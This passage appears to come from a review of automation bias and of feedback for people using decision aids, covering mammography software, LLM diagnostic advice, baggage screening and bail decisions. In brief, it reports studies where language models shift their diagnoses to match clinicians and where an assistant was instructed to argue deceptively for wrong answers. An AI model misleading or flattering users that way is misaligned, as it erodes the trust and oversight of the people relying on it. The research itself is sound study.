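Lopez and colleagues suggest getting the model's diagnosis before telling it the clinician's, at least with models that readily change their answers to match. A hospital can do this and still delay showing the model's answer to the clinician. The software can send the case to the model as soon as it arrives, store the response, and reveal it once the clinician has recorded an answer, so that neither answer influences the other.

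If the model has to see the physician's reasoning, it helps to add that the physician is unsure. Misleading reasoning reduced the share of runs in which GPT-5 listed the correct diagnosis from 75.5% to 65.1%. Adding a statement of uncertainty closed this gap and preserved the benefit of good expert input.

### The unaided-read rule in early mammography software

Delayed display is an old idea in breast screening. Innolitics' *P010034*, a record from January 2002, describes Second Look, a system that scanned mammogram films and marked suspicious areas. It was intended to draw the radiologist's attention to these areas "after the initial reading has been completed", so that the radiologist could find anything that reading had missed.

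Other products followed the same order. Innolitics' *KODAK MAMMOGRAPHY CAD ENGINE* describes software that marked masses and clusters of calcium specks, which the radiologist reviewed after reading the films unaided. Innolitics' *M-VU ALGORITHM ENGINE* describes a similar system, in which the radiologist went back to the marked areas after a conventional reading. Some manuals kept this rule after digital images replaced film. iCAD's *SecondLook Digital for Agfa CR Labeling and User Manual* (2023) instructs the radiologist to "always first perform a full conventional read".

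This could have been a two-decade field test of delayed display, but there seems to be little evidence on whether radiologists obeyed the rule. To find out, a hospital would have needed to record when each radiologist finished the first reading and when they first looked at the marks. Some systems could print the marks on paper, which leaves no record of when someone looked at them. Most radiologists in Mezrich and Siegel's 2013 survey seldom kept the marks at all.

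There is good reason to doubt that everyone complied. A busy radiologist could save time by looking at the marks first and would probably never be caught. The physicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues had just watched a demonstration of the procedure and had a facilitator available to help. Even so, 6 of the 43 in the AI-second group did not follow it in every case, and some of them pasted in the case without their own answers. All 27 in the AI-first group followed their simpler procedure.

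We therefore can't tell from the history of mammography software whether delayed display works in practice. The early systems relied on an instruction in a manual. A modern reading station can enforce the same rule by keeping the marks off the screen until the radiologist has saved an answer, and it can also record the times.

### Warning physicians about doubtful answers

Delayed display requires the same effort from the operator on every case, including the many in which the aid is right. An alternative is to show the aid's answer immediately and warn the operator when it looks unreliable. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

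The same problem had shown up in a 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Its 44 physicians had all been trained to use AI and could choose whether to consult the language model's advice. Those offered error-free advice scored 84.9%, while those offered advice that was sometimes wrong scored 73.3%.

In the newer trial, 72 physicians trained in AI worked through six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which they could consult or ignore. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with an accuracy score and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. The score was the average of ratings by three language models from different families.

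Physicians with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the control group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9, p = 0.016). This difference is larger than the one between the two orders in the trial by Everett and colleagues, but the trials are not comparable because half of the recommendations in the warning trial contained a planted error. Warnings would have fewer errors to prevent with an aid that seldom errs.

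The trial also cannot separate the effect of the reminder to be careful from the effect of the information in it. A red light means that other models disagree with ChatGPT, so it is also a second opinion. Physicians could come to depend on the lights as on any other aid, and a green light beside a wrong answer could make them less careful than no light at all. This is most likely when all the models make the same mistake. Having physicians answer first would still offer some protection in that case, so a hospital might reasonably use both methods, showing the recommendation and its traffic light together after the physician has answered.

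## Feedback on accuracy when the right answer comes late or never

With delayed display, a hospital records two answers for every mammogram, the radiologist's and the aid's. It can use them to give feedback on accuracy only if somebody knows whether the woman had cancer. The researchers in the soldier-detection experiments always knew the right answer, but few organisations do with live cases.

### Late answers and unchecked ones

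When a radiologist wrongly clears a woman, the first sign of the mistake may be an interval cancer, which is one diagnosed between screening appointments. According to *Breast screening: reporting, classification and monitoring of interval cancers* (2024), screening detects cancer in about 9 of every 1,000 women, and about 3 more have an interval cancer. Women in England are screened every three years, so a radiologist's score for this year's mammograms will be incomplete for another three years.

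Researchers can also wait years for outcomes. Women joined the Swedish MASAI trial between April 2021 and December 2022, but Gommers, Hernström and colleagues could not report its interval cancers until January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. Even in a trial this large, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

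When a baggage screener flags a bag, staff open it and the screener learns within minutes whether the alarm was false. But if the screener clears a bag with a knife in it and the owner never uses the knife, nobody finds out. Because screeners find out about their false alarms but almost none of their misses, they could come to believe that they are too cautious. An airport could open a random sample of cleared bags, but if one in 10,000 contained a weapon, staff would have to open about 10,000 to find one miss.

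### Decisions that hide the answer

Searching cleared bags is at least possible, but no one can find out whether a defendant held in jail would have missed a court date if released. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail to illustrate what researchers call the selective labels problem, in which earlier decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe.

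Suppose a judge releases 60 of 100 defendants, and 12 of the 60 miss court, a rate of 20%. If all 100 had been released, the rate could have been as low as 12%, if all 40 in jail had turned up, or as high as 52%, if none of them had. An aid may have recommended releasing some of the 40, but nobody can tell whether that was good advice. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) points out that evaluators can only compare the aid's predictions for these defendants with the judge's decisions.

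Differences between judges can supply some of the missing outcomes. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes studies that used the nearly random assignment of cases to strict and lenient judges. Suppose a strict judge releases 60 of 100 defendants and 12 miss court, while a lenient judge with a similar mix of defendants releases 80 of 100 and 20 miss court. If the lenient judge releases everyone the strict judge would have released, the 20 extra defendants account for the 8 extra missed dates, a rate of 40%. This gives an estimate for half of the people the strict judge jailed, but not for the other 20, whom both judges would jail.

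Some researchers fill in the missing outcomes by assuming a bad one wherever several decision-makers consistently refuse. This assumes that the decision-makers were right, which is what the feedback is supposed to test. The Wisconsin trial avoided such assumptions by comparing randomised groups, but that method evaluates a procedure, so a commissioner cannot learn from it whether they were right about a particular defendant.

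Child welfare agencies face the same problem as courts. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) notes that some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, can be observed only if the agency decides to investigate. The decision can also change the outcome. If an aid correctly warns that a child is at risk and the agency's help prevents the harm, the warning will look like a false alarm.

### Cancers the aid helped to find

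An aid can also change which right answers people find out. Lehnen and colleagues describe the ScreenTrustCAD trial, in which a mammogram with a high enough AI score went to a consensus discussion even if neither radiologist had selected it. Any cancer found that way is added to the cases the hospital uses to score its readers. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, a review, reports that detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screens with AI in Denmark. In a large German study, the rate was 6.7 with AI and 5.7 without.

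If a radiologist finds 7 cancers among 1,000 women and nobody knows of any others, the radiologist appears to have found 100% of the cancers. If an aid then brings the number of known cancers to 8.2 per 1,000, the same reading scores 85%.

An aid's measured sensitivity can rise because it detects additional cancers, even if just as many turn up later. Sensitivity is the share of known cancers that screening detects, and in MASAI it was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without. If both groups had had 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women, the rise in detection from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 would still have raised sensitivity to about 78%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the additional detections rather than from fewer interval cancers.

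That may still be a benefit, because screening aims to find cancers early. But screening also finds some slow-growing cancers that might never have caused harm, as NHS England acknowledges in *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10-year high* (2026). Finding one of these raises sensitivity as much as finding a dangerous one.

### How many scored cases a comparison takes

Even when the answers do arrive, an operator may see too few informative cases. Suppose the operator is wrong 20% of the time and the aid 10%. *Statistical primer* gives a formula for the number of cases needed in each of two groups to tell two such rates apart. If p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> are the rates and p̄ is their average, then

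n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842√(p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) + p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>))]² ÷ (p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>2</sub>)².

The constant 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and 0.842 to an 80% chance (the "power") of detecting the difference. For rates of 10% and 20%, the formula gives 199 cases per group, close to the 201 in MRC CBU's published table, *Sample sizes required per group for 80 power*. If the operator and aid judge the same cases and their errors are unrelated, about 200 cases in total are enough. The students in the soldier-detection experiments completed that many slides in one session.

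A radiologist's sensitivity can be measured only on women who have cancer. *Breast screening: guidance for image reading* (2024) sets a minimum of 5,000 cases a year for readers in England, of which at least 4,000 must be screening mammograms. NHS England reports that screening found 9.0 cancers per 1,000 women in 2024/25, so 4,000 mammograms would include about 36 detected cancers. Telling a sensitivity of 90% from one of 80% takes 201 cancers, or about five and a half years of reading at that rate, and four and a half if all 5,000 cases were screening mammograms. *Optimum screening mammography reading volumes* puts the American minimum at 480 a year. At the English detection rate, a reader who did no more than that would need nearly 50 years.

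These figures set a demanding standard, and weaker evidence still has some use. After one year and 36 cancers, an aid with 90% sensitivity would usually have detected more cancers than a reader with 80%, but about one time in seven it would have detected the same number or fewer. One year's results are therefore a poor basis for telling a radiologist to defer to the aid.

False alarms are much quicker to count than missed cancers. A radiologist who reads 4,000 screening mammograms a year sees those of 200 healthy women in under three weeks. A running total of all errors would therefore mostly reflect false alarms, and a radiologist who tried to lower it might call back fewer women and miss more cancers.

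Meanwhile, the aid may change. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, ran an older and a newer version of the same commercial software on 117,709 Norwegian examinations. The older version gave its highest risk score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had detected, and the newer one to 93.5%. Of the 200 interval cancers, 23 gained the highest score with the newer version and 24 lost it, so the overall share hardly changed (45.0% and 44.5%). A radiologist who had learned which cancers the old version tended to miss would have had to learn this again for the new one. Makers update such software regularly, so they could replace it several times in the five and a half years that the comparison takes.

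### Fictional threats in baggage scans

Airports avoid the wait by creating cases with known answers. Threat image projection inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the scan of a real passenger's bag. If the screener flags it, the system immediately reveals that the threat was fictional. The airport records the share of inserted threats that each screener detects. Under EU rules, screeners who fall below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

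*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) studied a European airport where screeners detected 88% of the inserted threats. Fifty-one screeners rated 600 of the images and considered 34% unrealistic, because the object seemed to pass through something else, lay at an odd angle, or was somewhere they thought no terrorist would have put it. The share was 65% for objects projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for those projected into a bag.

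Unrealistic threats are generally easier to spot, so the 88% is probably higher than the share of real weapons the screeners would find. The scores seem more useful for comparing screeners, since those who do well on inserted threats also do better on a certification test. The detection rate also doesn't count false alarms, so a screener who flagged every bag would score 100%.

Inserting threats changes how people search, because it makes threats much more common than they are in real luggage, and people miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students look for a letter T among Ls on 250 screens, 10% of which contained one. When the researchers added 50 screens that all contained a T, and gave feedback on those, the overall share rose to 25%. Students then found more of the Ts on the original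 screens, with hardly any false alarms.

This is good for security, but it means the inserted threats alter the performance they are meant to measure. A later experiment suggested that the improvement came from seeing targets more often rather than from the feedback. The improvement also depended on the extra targets resembling the real ones. When students had to look for two different letters, they improved most on the letter that appeared more often in the extra screens. If the same is true of luggage screening, an airport that mostly inserts guns may do little to help its screeners find explosives.

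To compare the screener with a decision aid, the airport would also have to run the aid on the altered images. If the airport inserted the gun after the aid had analysed the bag, the aid's failure to flag it would not be an error. Even if the aid analysed the altered images, the comparison would be uncertain, because a badly inserted image might be easier or harder for software to detect than for a person.

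### Test sets for radiologists

Radiologists have a similar substitute in standard sets of old mammograms with known outcomes. All breast-screening readers in the UK must take part in the PERFORMS scheme, which uses such sets. Chen, James and colleagues (2023), in *Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance of breast screening readers?*, describe its usual format as a set of 60 cases twice a year, with unusually many difficult cancers.

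Scores on these sets are somewhat related to everyday performance. *Can real-life screening performance be predicted by an individual's PERFORMS data?* (Chen, James and colleagues, 2019) compared the scores of 447 readers with three years of their screening results. Readers who found many cancers in practice scored better than readers who found few cancers and called back many healthy women. *Test-set results can predict participants' development in breast-screen cancer detection* (2024) followed 41 readers. Those who detected more of the cancers in a test set tended to improve more at detecting cancer in their clinics, but those who correctly cleared more of the healthy women in the test set tended to improve less. Perhaps some readers found more cancers simply because they were more willing to call women back.

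When a hospital compares a reader with an aid, a test set provides the answers immediately, unlike live cases, and the hospital can run each new version of the software on the same images before anyone uses it. But a test set is not a fast way to accumulate evidence. If a third of the 120 PERFORMS cases a year were cancers, a reader would see 40 cancers a year in the test, about as many as a reader with the minimum workload sees in the clinic. The result would also be misleading if the maker had trained its software on the same images.

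The main distortion in test sets is their high rate of cancer. *Surgical and Radiology Trainees' Proficiency in Reading Mammograms* used an Australian set in which 6 of 20 women had cancer, more than 30 times the rate in English screening. Suppose an aid catches 90% of cancers and clears 90% of healthy women. About 79% of its warnings would be right in a set like that, but only about 8% would be right in screening with 9 cancers per 1,000 women. A radiologist who learned from the test set how much to trust the aid's warnings would trust them far too much in the clinic. Sensitivity carries over better, but not perfectly, because readers who know that a set is full of cancers are likely to search harder.

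### Planted wrong answers

A screener who is good at finding guns without the aid may still miss one when the aid marks nothing. To measure this reliance, an organisation needs cases where it knows the aid is wrong. Asking operators how much they trust the aid does not measure reliance, because people do not always rely on what they trust.

Experimenters often plant such mistakes, as Dratsch and colleagues did for radiologists and Qazi and colleagues for physicians. Nobody seems to have published results from planting errors in everyday work, where an operator might see one every few weeks instead of several in an hour. People may be less alert to mistakes that rare, so the laboratory figures could overstate how many they would catch.

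A drill in everyday work must not put anyone at risk. An airport could add a fictional gun to a bag's X-ray image and suppress the outline the aid would draw around it. Missing the gun would harm nobody, as long as somebody still checked the bag's real contents. A hospital could add an old mammogram to the day's list under a test identity, showing a cancer that doctors have already treated, and remove the aid's mark from the cancer. Altering the aid's answer for a patient who is waiting for a result would be much harder to justify.

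The drill should also include cases where the aid is right and operators often go wrong. Otherwise, an operator who rejected everything the aid suggested would get a perfect score.

Planted errors make the aid look worse than it is. If an aid is wrong in 1 case out of 20 and the organisation adds one planted error for every 20 real cases, operators will see 2 errors in 21, nearly double the true rate. Telling operators immediately afterwards which errors were planted should reduce this distortion. But operators used to drills may dismiss a strange but real result as another drill.

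It would also take many drills to show that one operator has improved. According to the MRC CBU table, showing that an operator now catches 70% of planted errors instead of 50% takes 95 of them before a training course and 95 after. At one per operator per week, that is more than three and a half years for one operator but less than five months for a department of ten, so drills are better suited to judging a department than a person.

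None of this works when a question has no right answer, because nobody can then plant a wrong one. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that people also consult language models about life choices and ethical questions, which have no clear benchmark.

### Expert review of past cases

Experts can review cases that operators have already decided. In English breast screening, at least two reviewers re-examine the earlier mammograms of women with interval cancers. They first work independently, without seeing the images taken at diagnosis, and then check whether anything they found matches the site of the tumour. They classify a mammogram as "unsatisfactory" only if the cancer was obvious and all of them would have called the woman back.

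Reviewing the earlier mammogram separates real mistakes from cancers that most readers would have missed. According to the English guidance on interval cancers, the earlier mammogram shows nothing in about 80% of cases. Another 13% show signs so subtle that most readers would have missed them, and most readers would have caught the remaining 7%. A hospital that counted every interval cancer as the radiologist's error would therefore be unfair about nine times in ten.

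Experts do not always agree on how to classify interval cancers. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), reviewers judged that radiologists had potentially missed 31% of 119 Swiss interval cancers. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (2026) classified 17% of 46 cancers as false negatives and another 22% as showing minimal but significant signs. Different definitions and types of image explain some of this variation. But *Interval cancers explained in the NHS breast screening programme* mentions a national survey in which English screening units also classified such cases differently.

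Hindsight is hard to remove because the reviewers know that every woman whose mammogram they are reviewing developed cancer. Mixing in mammograms from women who stayed healthy would help. Reviewing a random sample of cleared mammograms would avoid the problem, but would turn up very few missed cancers. At 3 interval cancers per 1,000 women, with visible signs in only a fifth, a sample of 1,000 mammograms would contain on average fewer than one missed cancer that a reviewer could see.

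The choice of cases to review can also favour the aid or the operator. A hospital that reviews only the cases where the two disagreed will never find a cancer that both missed, while one that reviews only cancers will learn nothing about false alarms.

### Agreement as a warning sign

The easiest substitute is to count how often the operator and the aid agree, which doesn't require knowing the right answer. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* with two commercial AI systems for chest X-rays at two NHS trusts. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the monitoring platform.

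The study simulated everyday use with old X-rays, so no patient's care depended on it. Each trust had four readers, two for each AI system. Each reader reviewed 180 X-rays over three months, in ten sessions of 18. They saw the AI's findings and either accepted all of them or rejected the output and chose a reason from a list. They could not see the original radiology reports.

At the first trust, agreement started at about 72% and did not change. At the second, it rose steadily, from about 70% to a little over 80% according to the researchers' statistical model (p = 0.020). The readers at the first trust were experienced radiographers with time set aside for the task. Those at the second were senior radiology trainees who fitted it around their clinical work and on-call shifts, so the rise could reflect tiredness, inexperience or growing familiarity with the AI.

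The evidence for any individual reader was weaker. One of the four readers at the second trust agreed with the AI more over time and another agreed less, but no reader's agreement crossed the limits the researchers had set for a change too large to be chance. The researchers also did not control how difficult the X-rays were in each session.

Above all, nobody knew which of the AI's findings were right. Luis and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish automation bias from well-founded trust. Suppose an aid is right in 80 cases out of 100, and a reader who accepts or rejects its answers agrees with it 70% of the time. A rise to 82% could then mean either of two very different things:

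| | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Agreement | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60 | 10 | 70% | 70% |
| Later, if the reader has learned when the aid is right | 76 | 6 | 82% | 90% |
| Later, if the reader has stopped checking | 64 | 18 | 82% | 66% |

Steady agreement is no guarantee either, because a reader could accept more wrong answers and fewer right ones without changing the total.

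Still, a change in agreement is a good reason to investigate, and it shows up years before interval cancers could. The hospital should keep the records long enough to compare them with the right answers when those become available. The FAMOS platform stored raw data for only 30 days, and the researchers lost part of their analysis for the second trust because they extracted the data too late. A breast-screening unit with the same policy would delete the aid's answers long before most interval cancers appeared.

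When a department's readers start agreeing with the aid more often, the department can find out why by testing them on old cases with known answers, including some that the aid got wrong. To tell whether readers who used to catch 80% of the aid's errors now catch only half, it needs to test them on about 40 errors before the rise in agreement and 40 after it. The first test therefore has to take place before the department has any reason to worry.

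## What feedback should tell the operator

Suppose a hospital has a batch of mammograms and knows which women had cancer, because it waited for interval cancers to appear or used old cases. For each mammogram, it also has the radiologist's first answer, the software's answer and the radiologist's final decision. It still has to decide how much of this to tell the radiologist, and in what form.

Giving the operator no feedback is a poor option. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer reasoning questions with two possible answers and then discuss five of them with an adviser, usually a language model. They told the model which answer to argue for, making it always right, always wrong or right half the time. After four conversations, they measured how often it talked people out of their answer to a fifth question.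 When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, an assistant that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, compared with 21% for one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so a good record gave the assistant no advantage.

Even with feedback, people learned less than they could have. In the first experiment, the last question was one that each of the 123 students was unsure about. An assistant that had been wrong four times in a row still persuaded 61% of them, although feedback had shown them every error. When there are only two answers, an adviser who is always wrong is as useful as one who is always right, because people can choose the opposite. These assistants were trying to persuade, which mammogram software does not do, so fewer users would probably keep following a bad mammogram aid.

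People who get little feedback still form an opinion of the aid. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) cites research by Lu and Yin showing that these people adopt rules of thumb, which can lead them to rely on the aid too much or too little. An operator may be tempted to judge the aid by how often it agrees with them, but an aid that shared all of their mistakes would then look perfect.

### The aid's errors, the operator's, or both

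Wiczorek and Meyer note in *Effects of trust, self-confidence, and feedback on the use of decision automation* that operators often rely too little on alarm systems, and that the operator and alarm together then distinguish danger from safety less accurately than the alarm does alone. The cause may be overconfidence, low trust in the alarm or both, so feedback on only the alarm's errors, or only the operator's, may not address it.

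Sarter and Lu (2019), in *Feedback on system or operator performance*, had twenty people identify targets with an aid whose reliability changed. Ten received feedback on the aid's performance and ten on their own. Feedback on the aid made people quicker to adjust their view of its reliability, especially when the change was large and long-lasting, but it affected neither their trust ratings nor their performance. With ten people in each group, only a very large difference would have been easy to detect. The result still makes sense, because someone who learns that an aid has dropped from 90% to 70% reliability cannot tell whether to stop using it without knowing if they can beat 70% themselves.

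So the hospital should report both the aid's score and the radiologist's, but the radiologist's score has to come from the answers they gave before seeing the aid's. In the hundred-case example near the start, the operator scored 75 alone, the aid scored 80, and the operator scored 84 with the aid's help. An operator who is shown 84 against 80 may conclude that the aid is no use to them. The fair comparison is 75 against 80, which the hospital can make only if it stored the first answers.

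Those first answers also allow a report on reliance itself, such as the 6 cases that operator lost to misuse and the 5 lost to disuse, which neither overall score shows. But the numbers are small, and an operator who reads much into the difference between 6 and 5 will be reacting to chance.

### Every case or only the totals

The next choice is whether to report each result as it comes or give a total later. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* shows how people react to individual results. Participants in the experiment tried to pick out pictures they had seen before. They answered, saw the aid's recommendation, answered again and learned whether their final answer was right. They did this 40 times, rating their trust in the aid from 0 to 100 each time.

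| First answer | Aid's answer | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

On a simple average of these rows, trust in the aid fell 4.3 points after an error and rose about 1.6 points after a correct answer, so the aid needed nearly three correct answers to make up for one error. At those rates, trust would decline unless the aid was right at least 73% of the time. This threshold is rough because trust tends to level off with experience, but it suggests that someone who is right 60% of the time could gradually lose trust in an aid that is right 70% of the time, even though they would do better to follow it. Jones and colleagues noticed a similar imbalance. Their participants mostly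 relied on the assistant from the beginning, but relied on it less when they saw evidence of errors.

The participants' trust was still higher for more reliable aids. By the last picture, it averaged 57 for an aid that was right 70% of the time, 74 for one that was right 80% of the time and 82 for one that was right 90% of the time. Forty results were enough for people to form a sensible opinion of the aid, even though each failure affected their trust more than each success did.

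The table also shows that when participants had first answered correctly and the aid was wrong, they lost more trust if they switched to its answer (5.0 points) than if they kept their own (3.7), even though the aid had made the same kind of mistake in both cases. If a hospital reports only whether the final decision was right, radiologists may similarly blame the software more for errors they accepted than for errors they caught. The hospital could avoid this by reporting separately whether the software's answer was right.

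Totals avoid repeatedly reminding people of the aid's failures, but they can hide where those failures occur. Imagine 200 mammograms, of which 160 come from a new scanner and 40 from an old one:

| | New scanner (160) | Old scanner (40) | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Software alone | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Software for the new scanner, radiologist for the old | 4 | 8 | 12 |

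A radiologist who knows only the totals should always follow the software, and will make 20 errors. One who sees the result of every case may notice that the software performs poorly with the old scanner, and can then cut the errors to 12. But these results will also include the software's obvious errors, which badly damage trust. If the radiologist stops using the software because of them, the number of errors will go back up to 40.

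Case-by-case reports could therefore prevent 8 errors or cause 20. If those were the only two outcomes, the reports would be worth giving as long as the chance of putting the radiologist off the aid was below 8 in 28, or about 29%. Nobody knows the chance for a given department. It is probably higher for an aid whose mistakes look silly, and lower for radiologists who have been told to expect mistakes.

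A good compromise is to report separate totals for each scanner. The radiologist then learns where the software fails without seeing every failure. But somebody must think of the right categories beforehand, whereas individual results might reveal a pattern nobody expected. Smaller categories also take longer to collect enough cases. It takes about 80 mammograms from the old scanner to tell a 40% error rate from a 20% one, by the formula used earlier for comparing two error rates. If one mammogram in five comes from that scanner, the department has to score about 400 in total.

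### When the aid gets better or worse

A running total is also slow to show a change. If an aid is right in 162 of its first 180 cases (90%) and then in only 14 of the next 20 (70%), its running total is still 88%. A separate total for the latest 20 cases would show the drop at once. An aid that was still 90% accurate would get 14 or fewer right in a batch of 20 only about 1% of the time. A department that checks every new batch will still get an occasional false alarm.

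People adapt on their own when an aid gets worse, but slowly. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) reanalysed data from five earlier studies. In one, people solved chess problems with an AI whose advice suddenly got worse. Their performance dropped sharply, then partly recovered over the remaining ten trials.

Operators may find it harder to notice when an aid improves than when it gets worse. In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues had people identify the dominant colour in an image 300 times, with a recommendation from an automated aid. When the aid's reliability fell from 100% to 50%, trust began high and fell too. But trust also fell when reliability rose from 50% to 100%. It increased only in a group whose aid started at 70%.

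In a blog post about the study, *Most people don't trust automation and it gets worse*, one of the researchers adds that trust kept falling even after the aid had become perfect. The researcher suggests that participants had learned early on to ignore the recommendations and so stopped checking their quality, and also mentions that participants received no direct feedback on performance. If the lack of feedback was part of the problem, telling people that the aid had been right in its last 50 cases might have restored some trust, but the experiment did not test this.

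Rittenberg and colleagues recommend that people start using an aid only once it is reliable enough. A hospital that has already introduced a poor version cannot follow this advice, but when it installs a better one, it can at least start a new total so that the old version's errors do not count against the new version.

### Explaining the errors

Trust might also survive an error better if the operator knows why it happened. In Study 3 of their 2003 paper, Dzindolet and colleagues told some participants why the aid might make mistakes. The explanation increased both trust and reliance. This was an improvement when the aid was superior, but the explanation also increased reliance on an inferior aid, which participants should have ignored.

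This might happen because a student who learns that a contrast detector can mistake a tree's shadow for a person may see the next false alarm as an understandable slip, not as evidence that the detector is useless. But the same explanation would fit 10 such errors as well as 80, so it gives the student no reason to trust the detector more than its score justifies. A hospital that explains its software's errors should therefore also report how many there are.

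An explanation of an aid's errors is more useful if it helps operators predict the next one. A radiologist who is told that the software often misreads images from the old scanner knows when to be careful, while being told that no software is perfect only makes errors easier to forgive.

Operators are unlikely to work out from scores alone why an aid was wrong. At the end of their first experiment, Jones and colleagues asked students how often the assistant had been wrong and why. Students with the always-wrong assistant knew that it had often been wrong. But they rated honest mistakes (5.7 on a seven-point scale) and deliberate instructions to mislead (5.9) about equally likely, even though the researchers had instructed the assistant to mislead them.

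Telling operators that their trust is misplaced also seems to do little good unless they learn something about the case, such as what is wrong with the advice. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice*, Tatasciore and Loft (2025) had people manage missions for uninhabited vehicles by agreeing or disagreeing with automated advice. When participants' trust was inappropriate, some received a message telling them to take their time and check the display carefully. These messages did not make them better at telling good advice from bad, but a more transparent display did. It also led to faster decisions and a lower perceived workload.

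### Practice before the real work

Operators could get much of this feedback in training on old cases, before they use the aid on live ones. Training is also a better place to show obvious errors, because an instructor can present them alongside the many cases the aid gets right. But the mix has to be realistic, because operators who see only the aid's successes in training will start work trusting it too much, as the radiologists in the mammogram experiment may have done after ten correct suggestions.

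Patton, Clegg and colleagues (2025), in *(Some) Benefits in Operator Decisions to Use AI After Experiencing Optimal Outcomes*, tried training people by making them use an aid. Participants gathered evidence about how ships were moving, with help from a machine-learning system. During training, they had to collect a lot of evidence and use the system often. When they could choose for themselves, they did both less, but they still performed better than in trials without the system. This is encouraging, but a comparison with unaided trials cannot separate the benefit of the training from that of having the aid.

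Practice may help even when nobody knows the right answers. In an online experiment in *Training Towards Critical Use* (2023), novices practised screening reports of child maltreatment with an AI's predictions. They came to disagree with the AI in much the same pattern as experienced workers did. Their explanations show that they used the written account of each case, which was not available to the AI, to judge when to rely on its predictions. Resembling experienced workers is a reasonable goal for novices, but experienced workers can also be wrong, and their errors are hard to detect without ground truth.

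People can get better at judging their own performance without making better decisions. In another dataset that Liu reanalysed, a tutorial on logical reasoning made people's assessments of their own performance more accurate, but their performance on the challenging cases stayed about the same. Training can also make people more suspicious of advice in general, rather than better at telling good advice from bad. In the art-judging data Liu used, the people who coped best with misleading AI advice tended to do worse when the advice was correct.

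### Asking operators how much they trust the aid

A hospital might check whether its feedback is working by asking radiologists to rate their trust in the software, but giving these ratings can change what the radiologists do. In Torner (2023), *The Effect of Intermediate Trust Ratings on Automation Reliance*, 118 people identified drones in images with the help of an aid. Rating their trust during the task made participants rely on the aid more and report higher trust afterwards, but it did not affect their response times.

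Torner suggests that such ratings could help calibrate reliance. They would help people who rely too little on a good aid, but relying more on a poor one is misuse. The finding also matters for research, because the participants in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* rated their trust 40 times in about ten minutes and might have reacted differently to the aid's errors if they had not been asked so often.

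Asking people about trust doesn't always have a noticeable effect. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), an interface required people to enter their confidence in their own answer and their estimate of the AI's confidence. This made no significant difference to how satisfied they were or how accurate they thought the AI was. This finding is compatible with the earlier result, because people may rely more on an aid without thinking any better of it.

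### Knowing the better option and choosing the other

All of these reports are meant to give operators an accurate picture of the aid and of themselves. They can prevent appraisal errors, where the operator misjudges which of the two is more accurate. They are less suited to preventing intent errors, where the operator knows which is more accurate but relies on the other anyway. A radiologist may believe the report and still ignore the more accurate software because they see reading mammograms as their own job. Intent errors can also lead to misuse, as when a tired operator accepts an aid's answers despite knowing that the aid is less accurate than they are.

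Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2007), in *Automation Usage Decisions*, used a target-detection task in which they tried to reduce appraisal errors with feedback on performance and intent errors with an exercise called scenario training. Disuse was 84% among participants who received neither, 55% among those who received only feedback, and 29% among those who received both.

Feedback therefore reduced disuse by 29 percentage points, to 55%, and adding the training reduced it by another 26, to 29%. If everyone had understood and believed the feedback, the 55% that remained with feedback alone would have consisted entirely of intent errors. Some participants may have doubted the figures or thought they would do better next time, which would still be an appraisal error. But the training made a large difference among people who already had the feedback, so it is hard to attribute all of the remaining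 disuse to ignorance of the scores.

One source of intent errors is competition with the machine. In *Effects of Human–Machine Competition on Intent Errors in a Target Detection Task*, Beck, McKinney and colleagues (2009) told participants how many errors an automated device and a human had made. For some participants, that human was themselves, and they chose between relying on the device and on their own performance. The others chose between the device and another person. Participants who chose between the device and themselves showed more disuse and less misuse.

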